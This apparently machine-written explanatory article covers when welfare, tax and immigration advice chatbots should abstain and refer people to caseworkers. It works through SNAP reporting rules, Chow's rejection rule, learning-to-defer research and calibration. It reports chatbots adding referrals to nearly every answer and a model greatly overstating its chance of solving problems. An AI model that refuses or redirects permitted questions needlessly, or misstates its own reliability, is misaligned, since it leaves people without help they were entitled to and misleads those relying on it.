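# When AI assistants for welfare, tax and immigration advice should abstain and refer people to a human caseworker

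## Advice assistants, the people who use them, and the ways of not answering

An advice assistant is a computer system that answers a person's questions about public rules and services but does not decide that person's case. Most new ones run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Singapore's government has one called Chat.Gov.SG, and the UK's has GOV.UK Chat. Charities and companies run others, and many people use a general-purpose chatbot instead. People ask about benefits, tax, visas, childcare and housing. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions "citizen queries" and notes that they are often extremely specific to the person asking. This makes them hard for an assistant to answer, because the rule may be public while only the asker or an agency has the facts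 that determine how it applies.

A woman in the United States buys food with help from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a federal program, formerly called food stamps, that the states run. Her employer has cut her hours, and she asks an assistant whether she has to report it. The right answer depends on her state, her age, the age of her youngest child, how many hours she still works and the reporting category the state has assigned to her household. If the assistant gets it wrong, she can lose the benefit.

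### Advice and decisions

If the woman does report her hours, a state official decides whether her benefit changes. The state must send the household a notice before it reduces or ends SNAP benefits, according to *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026), a set of answers for state agencies from the USDA Food and Nutrition Administration, the federal body that oversees the scheme. If the person has lost eligibility under the work rules, the notice must also explain how to regain it.

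Unlike an official decision, an assistant's reply of "no need to report" comes with no formal notice and gives the person nothing to appeal. Operators usually draw the line between advice and decisions themselves. Singapore's SupportGoWhere page *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* tells users that the assistant does not assess eligibility or make decisions, and directs them to the relevant agency for both. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, made decisions, automatically raising debts against welfare recipients.) The distinction matters more to the agency than to the person, because someone who believes an assistant's "you do not qualify" behaves as if an official had refused her, but has no letter and no right of appeal.

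Chat.Gov.SG composes its replies by summarising official websites, which is consistent with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the system first searches trusted documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Staff can correct an answer by correcting the source document, but the answer will be out of date if the document is.

### Errors that leave no record

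Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a man that he qualifies for a benefit. He applies, and an official's refusal leaves a letter and a file entry. If the assistant instead wrongly tells him that he does not qualify, he never applies, so no official hears of him. Majithia and colleagues call the harm from this sort of misinformation "likely invisible".

Official statistics also miss people who didn't apply because of bad advice. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes two measures, neither of which covers them. Payment error rates cover households that received benefits. Case and procedural error rates cover households that a state turned down, suspended or cut off; in the 2023 fiscal year, 17% of those actions were inaccurate. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) cautions that researchers must rely on household surveys to estimate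 how many eligible people don't apply, and that these estimates contain some error. The estimates also don't show how many of those people stayed away because of something they heard.

An American regulation illustrates how such an error can come to light. Under the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, a person who did not apply because the agency's staff misinformed her can later have her application treated as if she had filed it earlier. In one of the regulation's two invented examples, a widow of 60 asks about widow's benefits, an employee tells her she must be 62, and she does not return for two years. In the other, an employee tells a woman of 22 who is too ill to work that she lacks the work record for disability insurance, overlooking the special rules for people disabled before 31. She learns of the mistake a year later, from an article she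 happens to read.

The remedy is narrow, because the misinformation must have come from an employee acting in an official capacity, in reply to a specific request. The agency prefers written evidence, such as its own record of the call, and will not accept the person's word alone. Neither a general leaflet nor information from another government body counts as satisfactory proof. The text dates from 1994 and has no provision for answers from software, and a charity's assistant would plainly fall outside it. A saved transcript would at least give a misled person a record to show, and the UK government's guidance *Using chatbots and webchat tools* already recommends letting users download one or receive it by email.

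The Social Security rule also treats *incomplete* information as misinformation if the employee knew, or should have known, the facts that made it incomplete. This standard is demanding, but the case of the woman with the cut hours shows why it is sensible. Under Louisiana's manual for SNAP staff, *SNAP Introduction* (2026), most households have to report very little between scheduled reports. For many of them, "no, you don't have to report it" would be true. But a household can also report any change that might raise its benefit, and the state will adjust the amount if the household sends proof. A fall in earnings is often such a change. If the woman is told only that she doesn't have to report it, she may go months with less food money than she could have had, and she has no reason to complain because nobody told her anything false.

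This skews what developers learn. Complaints and appeals come from people who found out something had gone wrong. An assistant tuned on that feedback will get better at avoiding the false "yes" but may not get better at avoiding the false "no". Needless referrals also tend to go unreported, since people who give up in a telephone queue seldom write in about it.

### Which human?

"Contact a caseworker" can mean several quite different people.

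An agency official works for the body that pays the benefit, collects the tax or grants the visa. Officials can open the file, correct it and, within their authority, decide the case. ACCESS NYC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives New Yorkers who want to know how SNAP's work rules apply to them the hotline of the Human Resources Administration, the city agency that will also inform them whether they have to meet the rules. Talking to an official can also affect a person's case. Louisiana's staff must take timely action on a change that a household reports outside its scheduled report, so someone who calls only to ask a question may lead staff to act on her case. That is often what she needs, but it may not be if she fears a debt or if someone in her home has an uncertain immigration status.

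A charity caseworker, for example at a food bank or advice centre, is on the person's side and can go through a letter with her, help her gather payslips and ring the agency with her permission. Usually the caseworker cannot see the agency's file and has no power over the outcome.

Licensed advisers are lawyers, accredited immigration representatives and tax professionals whom the law allows to advise on a case and, often, to argue it. They answer to a regulator or professional body for what they say. They are also scarce, and many charge fees. Some questions need a licensed adviser. For example, an assistant should refer a man facing deportation to one rather than to the immigration authority's helpline, because the authority is the opposing party in his case.

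### Vulnerability as circumstance

A vulnerable user is a person whose circumstances make an error more harmful, or harder to notice, contest or survive. This definition follows the approach of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* defines a vulnerable customer as someone who is "especially susceptible to harm" because of personal circumstances, particularly when the firm does not take appropriate care. The guidance treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk. In advice, too, anybody can move along that spectrum, and the conduct of the organisation giving it helps determine how much harm follows.

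The circumstances that matter most here are poverty, disability, limited command of the language, insecure immigration status, a crisis at home and a close deadline, and their effects add up when a person faces several at once. A late answer that would only annoy someone with savings can leave a person without savings unable to buy food. If she also reads English poorly, she may not notice when an answer is wrong.

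Deadlines are the clearest example of why a fixed list of vulnerable groups would fail. According to Montana's Department of Public Health and Human Services, a SNAP recipient under the work rules whose hours fall below 20 a week must report it by the 10th of the following month. If a recipient's hours fall in June and she asks an assistant about it on 20 June, the assistant can suggest that she request a callback, with little at stake. On 9 July, the same suggestion could make her miss the deadline. Only the date has changed, so a system that assigned her to a category when she first logged in would not account for the closer deadline.

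### Four reasons to hold back

Abstention means withholding a definite answer to all or part of a question. Majithia and colleagues note that it keeps a model from spreading information that could put a user at risk, but that too much of it leaves people to find things out for themselves. They count refusals and admissions of ignorance as abstentions, but not answers that come with a warning or a suggestion to see an expert. By this coarse measure, none of the 11 models they tested abstained on more than 1.6% of questions. The low rate does not by itself show that the models were overconfident, because the team had generated the questions from government web pages that contained the answers. It also does not show whether the abstentions were useful, which depends on why the model abstained.

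**When facts about the person are missing, the assistant should ask for them.** The woman has not said where she lives, and SNAP reporting rules vary by state. *State Options Report* (McConnell, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules that 53 state and territorial agencies used in October 2024. Thirty-two used only "simplified" reporting, 19 used both simplified reporting and the stricter "change" reporting, Mississippi used only change reporting, and Minnesota used both plus a monthly system. Under change reporting, a household has roughly ten days to report certain changes. Under simplified reporting, it reports periodically, and between those reports only if its income rises above 130% of the federal poverty level, someone wins a substantial sum by gambling, or the hours of an adult subject to SNAP's time limit drop below 20 a week.

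The time limit gives certain adults only three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for at least 80 hours a month. So in Louisiana, a 40-year-old whose hours fall to 15 a week would have to report the cut if she lives alone, but not between scheduled reports if she has a six-year-old at home. If she has the child, she must still declare the cut on the report due midway through her benefit period if her earnings have changed by more than $100. An assistant can largely work out whether she must report a cut by asking about her state, her age, any children at home, any condition that keeps her from working, and her average hours over the month. It should ask for the average because the federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, averages the 20 hours a week over the month, so she may not have to report a single week below 20.

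**An assistant should answer in part when the rule is unclear or unpublished.** A federal law of July 2025 raised the upper age for the SNAP time limit from 54 to 64. It also narrowed the exception for people with a child in the household, from children under 18 to children under 14. *HR 1 Changes to SNAP Time Limits*, from the American anti-hunger group FRAC, notes that this brings parents and grandparents of teenagers under the limit for the first time. The USDA Food and Nutrition Administration confirmed the new ages to state agencies in June 2026. Its public page, *Work Requirements*, still listed the old ages after an update on 16 July, below a notice that the page would be revised once guidance was out.

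If the woman is 45, works 15 hours a week and has a son of 15, she is exempt from the time limit according to the public page. Under the current law she is subject to it, unless some other exception covers her, and she has to report. A RAG system that found only the public page could summarise it faithfully, cite an official source and still mislead her. A good partial answer would give her the established rule that an adult under the time limit must report a drop below 20 hours. It would also tell her that official sources disagree about who falls under the limit, and that the older page may not be safe to rely on. She would then know what to check and why it is urgent. The New Mexico Health Care Authority warns recipients that a month below 80 hours counts as a missed month, and that benefits may stop after three.

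**The assistant should refer her when the matter needs the case file, legal authority or a licence.** The woman may be unable to supply some facts too. Texas sorts SNAP households into reporting categories. Texas Health and Human Services' *MEPD and TWH Bulletin 26-09* puts a household in a stricter category if, for instance, the state has certified it for four months or less. That household must then report changes in its source of income or rate of pay. Time-limit status can also be an entry on the agency's system; NLS's *Changes to SNAP Benefits 2026* (2026), a legal-aid page, describes recipients as "coded". If she has never seen her code, asking her a clarifying question won't reveal it.

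The assistant should refer her to an agency official, since a charity caseworker cannot look up the code either. It can still shorten the call by suggesting she ask which reporting category her household is in, whether the time limit applies to her, and how many of her three months she has used. If she has already received a notice and wants to challenge it, a charity caseworker or a lawyer is the better choice. If she is not a citizen and worries about how a report might affect her immigration status, she needs a licensed immigration adviser.

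**A person in danger or distress needs a handover.** She might write next that the cupboards are empty and the children have not eaten since yesterday, which is more urgent than the reporting rule. A referral gives her a phone number or a link and leaves her to make contact herself, but she may have no phone credit and no patience left to tell her story again. A handover connects her directly to a human and passes on what she has already written. *Using chatbots and webchat tools* (April 2020) asks public bodies to provide a way to transfer to a real person, or to escalate by webchat or telephone. It is concerned with users stuck in a conversation loop and sets out nothing specific for people at risk. A handover also needs somebody available to take it. New Mexico takes calls about work hours from Monday to Friday, 7 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., so for someone who writes on a Saturday night, the assistant's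 operator must already have arranged a connection to an emergency food service or crisis line that is open.

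## Theory: when a referral does less expected harm than an answer

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when a machine should withhold an answer in 1957, in a paper on machines that recognise characters, and in 1970 worked out how errors trade off against rejections. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule as rejecting any case in which the likeliest answer has a probability below a chosen threshold. The threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with a rejection.

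Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a right one costs nothing, and withholding the answer costs r. If the answer has a chance p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)L on average. That is less than r when

p > 1 − r/L

If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and a referral does 10, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold rises to 99%.

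*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same logic to tests of language models. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and under such grading a guess always scores at least as well as abstaining.

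Chow's rule in this form treats r as constant. That is reasonable for a character reader, since a person can check a smudged letter in about the same time whichever letter it is. It is a poor fit for the woman whose employer has cut her hours. If the assistant withholds an answer, she has to ring a line that may be engaged and speak to an official who may be mistaken. Her reaction to the abstention also matters. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a system that sometimes abstains can make people who feel expert more receptive to its advice and people who feel inexpert less so. Someone asking about a benefit for the first time presumably feels inexpert.

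### The cost of a referral that fails

To drop the fixed cost, let q be the chance that a referral ends in correct help, L the harm of ending without that help, and d the cost of the delay and effort that the referral imposes, in the same units as L. Expected harm is the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability:

- Answering: (1 − p)L
- Referring: (1 − q)L + d

Answering does less expected harm when

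p > q − d/L

This is still Chow's rule, except that r is now (1 − q)L + d, so the expected harm of abstaining includes the harm from referrals that fail.

| Situation | L | d | q | Answer if p is above | Threshold if every referral worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate stakes, phone line open | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| High stakes, phone line open | 400 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| High stakes, phone line jammed | 400 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

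High stakes don't justify a referral by themselves, because a failed referral leaves the person with the same loss as a wrong answer. A larger L therefore makes both options worse. As L grows, d/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches q, so in this formula higher stakes only make the wait matter less by comparison. If r were fixed, the threshold 1 − r/L would approach 1 as L grows, and an assistant would be right to refer more and more readily as the stakes rise.

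If an answer is 70% likely to be right, with L at 400 and d at 20, giving it does an expected harm of 120. Referring the person does an expected harm of 60 if the phone line is open and 180 if it is jammed. Referral is therefore better only when the line is open, even though the question, the model and the stakes are the same in both cases.

By contrast, if L and d are both 10 and q is 0.9, the threshold is below zero. The assistant should then give its best answer however unsure it is, because the wait would do more harm than a referral could prevent.

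A referral works only if the person reaches somebody who gives a correct answer. If officials are right 90% of the time but only two callers in three get through, q is 0.6. (Later sections cover caseworkers' measured accuracy and waiting times.) The value of q also varies by place. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) describes how a 2012 law in England and Wales removed or limited legal aid for many welfare benefits, housing and non-asylum immigration matters. The number of offices doing such work fell, which helped to create what the Bach Commission called "advice deserts", areas where nobody offers legally aided advice. Telling someone there to contact a legal aid adviser is close to useless, even though the same referral is useful in a town with a law centre. Similarly, q is close to zero if a callback will come after the person's deadline.

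The formula does assume that a wrong answer and a failed referral leave the person equally badly off. Often they don't. A wrong answer may lead a man to withdraw an appeal, whereas an unanswered phone leaves him where he was. If W is the harm of a wrong answer and F the harm of a failed referral, the threshold becomes

1 − [(1 − q)F + d]/W

If F, d and q keep their values from the jammed line example (400, 20 and 0.6) but W is 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.82. So there is a good case for caution when a wrong answer does more damage than no answer, but not in every high-stakes case.

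A wrong answer can also do less harm than no answer. If an assistant wrongly suggests that a woman may qualify for a benefit, and an official will check her application anyway, she may lose an afternoon, whereas she may lose the benefit if she gets no help and never applies. With W at 50 and the other figures unchanged, the threshold is far below zero. The assistant therefore needs much less confidence to say "You may qualify, and it is worth applying" than to say "you do not qualify", at least where a mistaken application carries no penalty.

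### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to pass a case to a human when the human is expected to do better. Their method trains the model to minimize the sum of its own losses on the cases it keeps and the human's losses on the cases it passes on. They proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty whenever the model declines to answer, is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

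Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at spotting the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule with a fixed cost, it should pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. Madras and colleagues similarly argue that if the human decision-makers treat one group unfairly, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases. An advice assistant can also choose which human to refer people to. If an agency office tends to turn away people who speak little English, the assistant can refer them to a charity caseworker who will ring the office with them.

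Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. This is the threshold p > q, with no penalty for delay. They also allow a separate penalty for consulting the human, which can differ from case to case. As a fraction of the harm from one error, that penalty is d/L, and the rule becomes the one derived above. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as α times the human's error plus β. If a model error counts as 1, α is F/W and β is d/W, so this version also covers the unequal harms.

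Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to build the best possible model first and add a deferral rule afterwards. In their toy example, the data contain two groups, and a simple model can't fit both. The human classifies the larger group perfectly. A model trained on all the data is mediocre on both groups, but if the human handles the larger group, the model only has to fit the smaller one. An agency could apply the same idea without retraining a model. If its helpline is reliable on tax codes but has nobody who knows the rules for carers, working on the assistant's answers to carers will do more good than putting the same effort into tax codes.

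The experiments behind these methods are quite different from welfare advice. Mozannar and Sontag tested theirs on images, hate speech and chest X-rays, using simulated experts in much of the work, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data. Both set-ups assume that a deferred case always reaches the human, so their equivalent of q is the human's accuracy alone. It leaves out the possibility of an engaged phone line, which accounts for the whole difference in the third row of the table.

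### When there are too few caseworkers

The threshold considers one person at a time. If more people fall below it than caseworkers can see, the operator also has to choose among them. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved what the best policy is when humans can take only a fixed share of cases: send the ones where the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most. In the notation used here, and with the cost of delay included, the benefit of referring someone is

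(q − p)L − d

Suppose one caseworker is free and two people are waiting. In case A, p is 0.5, q is 0.6, L is 100 and d is 5, so a referral reduces expected harm by 5. In case B, p is 0.8, q is 0.95, L is 200 and d is 5, so a referral reduces expected harm by 25. Both people should see the caseworker if possible, but if there is only one slot, it should go to B, even though the model's confidence is much higher for B. The total expected harm is then 65. A system that referred the answer with the lowest confidence would give the slot to A, and the total would be 85.

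This ranking is uncomfortable because, followed mechanically, it can favor the person who is already easier to help. B may have the higher q because she speaks the official's language, has phone credit and keeps her letters in a folder, while A's may be lower because no interpreter is available. The formula doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, but it shows the value of an interpreter. If one raised A's q from 0.6 to 0.9, A's score would go from 5 to 35, and A would get the slot.

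Staff can handle only a limited number of cases in a shift. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each expert a maximum number of cases per period, because balancing work over a month is different from balancing it each day. A tax helpline with enough staff on average can still be overwhelmed in the week before a filing deadline. Tired staff may also make more mistakes, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the human's accuracy change with the work already done that day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most deferral methods learn their rule beforehand from old records. A rule learned in a quiet month would refer too many people to staff in a busy one.

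Each referral also lengthens the queue for everybody behind it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds this delay into a rule for social media platforms, where software decides which posts humans should review. The system sends a post for review only if the loss this avoids, suitably weighted, exceeds the estimated delay it imposes on other posts. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The paper shows that fixed thresholds can waste reviewers' time when the flow of posts and the number of reviewers vary. Similarly, a cautious assistant that refers thousands of people may lengthen the queue enough to lower q from 0.9 to 0.6, making its own referrals harmful. An operator that counts only the caller's own wait in d will miss this effect.

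In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive the best policy for a language model that can refer questions to a queue of experts. As the queue grows, the model needs less accuracy to answer alone. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, with a 35% chance each round that an expert could clear a question. By their formula, the best policy with those figures never refers a question when the model's answer is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. They assume that experts are always correct, and the threshold would be lower if experts made mistakes.

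Their system learns whether an answer was right only when it sends the question to an expert, and an advice assistant would have the same problem. If it becomes overconfident early on, it stops referring questions and never receives the corrections that would show the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. This precaution mattered most on a set of medical exam questions, where they measured confidence by agreement among 20 generated answers. Even when all 20 agreed, the two small models they tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated these scores as accurate built up 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. An advice operator can instead have staff check a random sample of answers afterwards, which uses staff time but makes no claimant wait.

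It may be better to spend the money on more caseworkers. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving a prediction system with expanding an agency's capacity to screen people, using theoretical models and a case study of long-term unemployment. Extra capacity did more good except where the system explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Finding the worst-off is a different task from giving advice, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But the formula supports the same conclusion when the line is jammed, because a better estimate of p helps sort people, but only more staff raise q.

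### Answering and referring at once, or asking first

An assistant can also answer a question and refer the person to a caseworker. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar option in a system that can classify an image alone, pass it to a particular expert, or combine its own prediction with that expert's. The researchers had to set a minimum share of images for the model to classify alone, because the humans were generally more accurate and the system would otherwise have almost always used them. Their software combines the two opinions, but a person who gets one answer from an assistant and another from an official has to do that herself.

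Suppose she acts on a correct answer if she gets one from either source, that the two err independently, and that a wrong answer does no damage before the human corrects it. She then ends up without help only if both fail, and the expected harm is (1 − p)(1 − q)L + d. For the jammed line, with p at 0.7, this is 68, compared with 120 for answering alone and 180 for referring alone. Adding a referral to an answer reduces expected harm whenever (1 − p)qL is greater than d, which here means whenever the answer is less than about 92% likely to be right.

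These assumptions favour doing both, because some people who get an answer won't ring. If half of them don't, the expected harm with the jammed line is 94, which is still better than answering alone. But with a good phone line (q at 0.9) and a poor answer (p at 0.5), doing both gives 120 if half don't ring, against 60 for referring alone, so an unreliable answer is worse than none when it stops people from calling a reliable helpline. The assistant and the official may also make the same mistake, for example if both take the SNAP time limit from the outdated federal page.

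Many chatbots already add referrals, but apparently with little regard to which answers need them. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 35,055 mental-health responses, 85% recommended consulting a professional, rising to 95% when a patient or caregiver asked the question. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that 81% of responses referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organisation, or 61.5% counting only firm recommendations. A referral attached to nearly every answer can't help a person tell which answers are unreliable. The legal audit also found that referrals became significantly less common after the first turn of a conversation. This is a problem because a person may well not mention the refusal letter or the deadline until her second or third message.

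An assistant can also ask a question before answering. In *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a paper on a tuberculosis test in Uganda, a doctor can treat the patient at once, do nothing, or test first. Another test is worth doing only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. Similarly, an assistant should ask for a missing fact, such as the age of a child at home, only if the reply could change its advice, because any other question just adds delay.

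### Can anyone supply the numbers?

These harms are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Nobody can say how many hours on hold equal a missed rent payment, let alone a deportation. Doctors have had the same problem since at least 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on how to determine this threshold, and that it varies with the patient's condition and with the weight that doctors and patients give to each risk. Doctors still act on such thresholds. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.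 It pilots a method that estimates thresholds by asking people to weigh harm and benefit intuitively.

The formula also asks for less than it seems to. Only the ratio d/L matters, and when the stakes are high that ratio is small. In the second row of the table it is 0.05. If a critic thinks the delay is twice as bad as assumed, the threshold moves from 0.85 to 0.80. The jammed phone line moves it to 0.55. In high-stakes cases, then, an argument about how to weigh the harms will usually matter less than finding out whether anybody answers the phone. (This holds for the simple formula. Where W and F differ widely, their ratio matters a great deal.)

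*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but an agency with a single assistant has a narrower task and could work with claimants and caseworkers to agree rough ratios for a dozen kinds of question. This won't satisfy someone who believes that a person facing deportation has a right to a human adviser whatever the odds, because no value of L can represent that right.

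The other main objection is that p and q are unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. Separate thresholds would also suit an advice assistant because a false "yes" and a false "no" can affect people very differently.

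An exact value of p is often unnecessary, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the assistant should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The same reasoning helps when q is uncertain. If an operator knows only that q is between 0.6 and 0.9, and d/L is 0.05, the threshold is between 0.55 and 0.85. The assistant should answer if p is above 0.85 and refer if it is below 0.55. The true value of q matters only for cases in between.

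The next section covers the technical problem of estimating p. An operator could estimate q mostly by telephoning people a month after a referral and asking whether they reached anyone and what happened. With 400 replies from a random sample, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The people who don't reply are probably also those who never reached a caseworker, so the estimate would tend to be too high.

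For some decisions, a fixed rule to refer people is safer than relying on estimates of this kind. If a wrong answer makes someone miss an appeal deadline, an official may be unable to put it right later, so W is very large and the threshold can come close to 1. A few hundred checked answers can't reliably distinguish a system that is right 97% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time. The mental-health professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reasoned similarly about crises. They generally supported referral to human care as the default because a model's output is too unpredictable, while accepting that a person might experience the referral as abandonment.

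A fixed rule for appeals should require more than a referral, because referring someone to a busy phone line can cause them to miss the deadline. Whenever someone mentions a refusal or a decision letter, the assistant should tell them that a time limit may apply, and that they should look for it in the letter now and ask how to lodge the appeal in time, even if their evidence is incomplete. It should then hand them over to an adviser if one is available. Operators should keep such rules few, since every automatic handover takes a caseworker away from somebody else.

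## Selective prediction: estimating whether an answer can be trusted

The rule for referrals requires an estimate of p, the chance that an answer is right. Nobody can observe p for a single answer, because that answer is either right or wrong. But a developer can score every answer, have staff check a sample, and count how often the high-scoring answers are right. Selective prediction is a family of methods that use such a score to decide which questions the model answers.

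### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system with two quantities. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains, let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let E stand for the average over all questions. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / coverage

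Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose staff have checked an assistant's answers to 1,000 benefits questions (the figures are invented):

| Answer if the score is at least | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 800 | 64 | 80% | 8% |
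| 0.80 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 20% | 1% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 withholds 300 answers, 54 wrong and 246 right. Raising it again to 0.95 withholds another 300, of which only 8 were wrong, so 292 people wait for a caseworker when the assistant could have answered them correctly.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some problems, a system that must never be wrong has to reject every case, even where a perfect rule exists. Accepting a small risk of error is more practical. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) had an image classifier make five guesses per picture. They could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that all five were wrong at most 2% of the time, while still answering for almost 60% of the pictures.

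### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of being right, so that of all the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

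If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 are right, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 55 are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is half of each gap added together, or 0.075. The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 0.9 confidence contributes 0.01 to that average if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, before dividing by the number of answers.

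A confidence score can rank answers correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to answers that are right 90% of the time and 0.95 to answers that are right 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups. But suppose an operator weighs the consequences of answering and abstaining, and decides that the assistant should answer only when it is more than 85% likely to be right. If the operator treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.85, the assistant will give both groups of answers.

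*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model's average estimate of its chance of resolving a conjecture was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between those figures, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence. Even so, the model more often than not gave higher probabilities to the problems it resolved. Scores can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. The invented assistant is right 85% of the time overall, so a score of 0.85 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

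Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. Platt scaling and isotonic regression use checked answers to convert raw scores into realistic frequencies without reversing their order. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested both on mathematics questions and found that whether a conversion carried over depended on the models and datasets. An operator that has recalibrated its assistant on income tax should therefore check the calibration again before relying on it for housing benefit.

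### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this average corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token.

According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), token probabilities can help estimate whether an answer to a factual question is correct, because a model that is guessing tends to choose less probable tokens. The paper compared this method with a trained router, a program that predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. The router had learned what easy questions looked like in one benchmark and performed far worse on another. Token probabilities remained more reliable because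 they measure the model's answer and do not depend on which questions people ask. This makes them attractive for an advice service, where the questions change with every government budget.

The probability of the answer token is a weaker signal in models that reason at length before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models either on worked examples of the right choice or with reinforcement learning, which let the model reason first and rewarded it for ending on the right choice. On a test of common sense, the largest model was more accurate with reinforcement learning than with examples (83.8% against 81.3%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher (14.8 percentage points against 6.0). By the time a reasoning model writes its final "yes", its reasoning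 has already determined the answer, so the probability of that token is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that averaging over the whole chain of reasoning recovers some of the lost information and ranks answers usefully.

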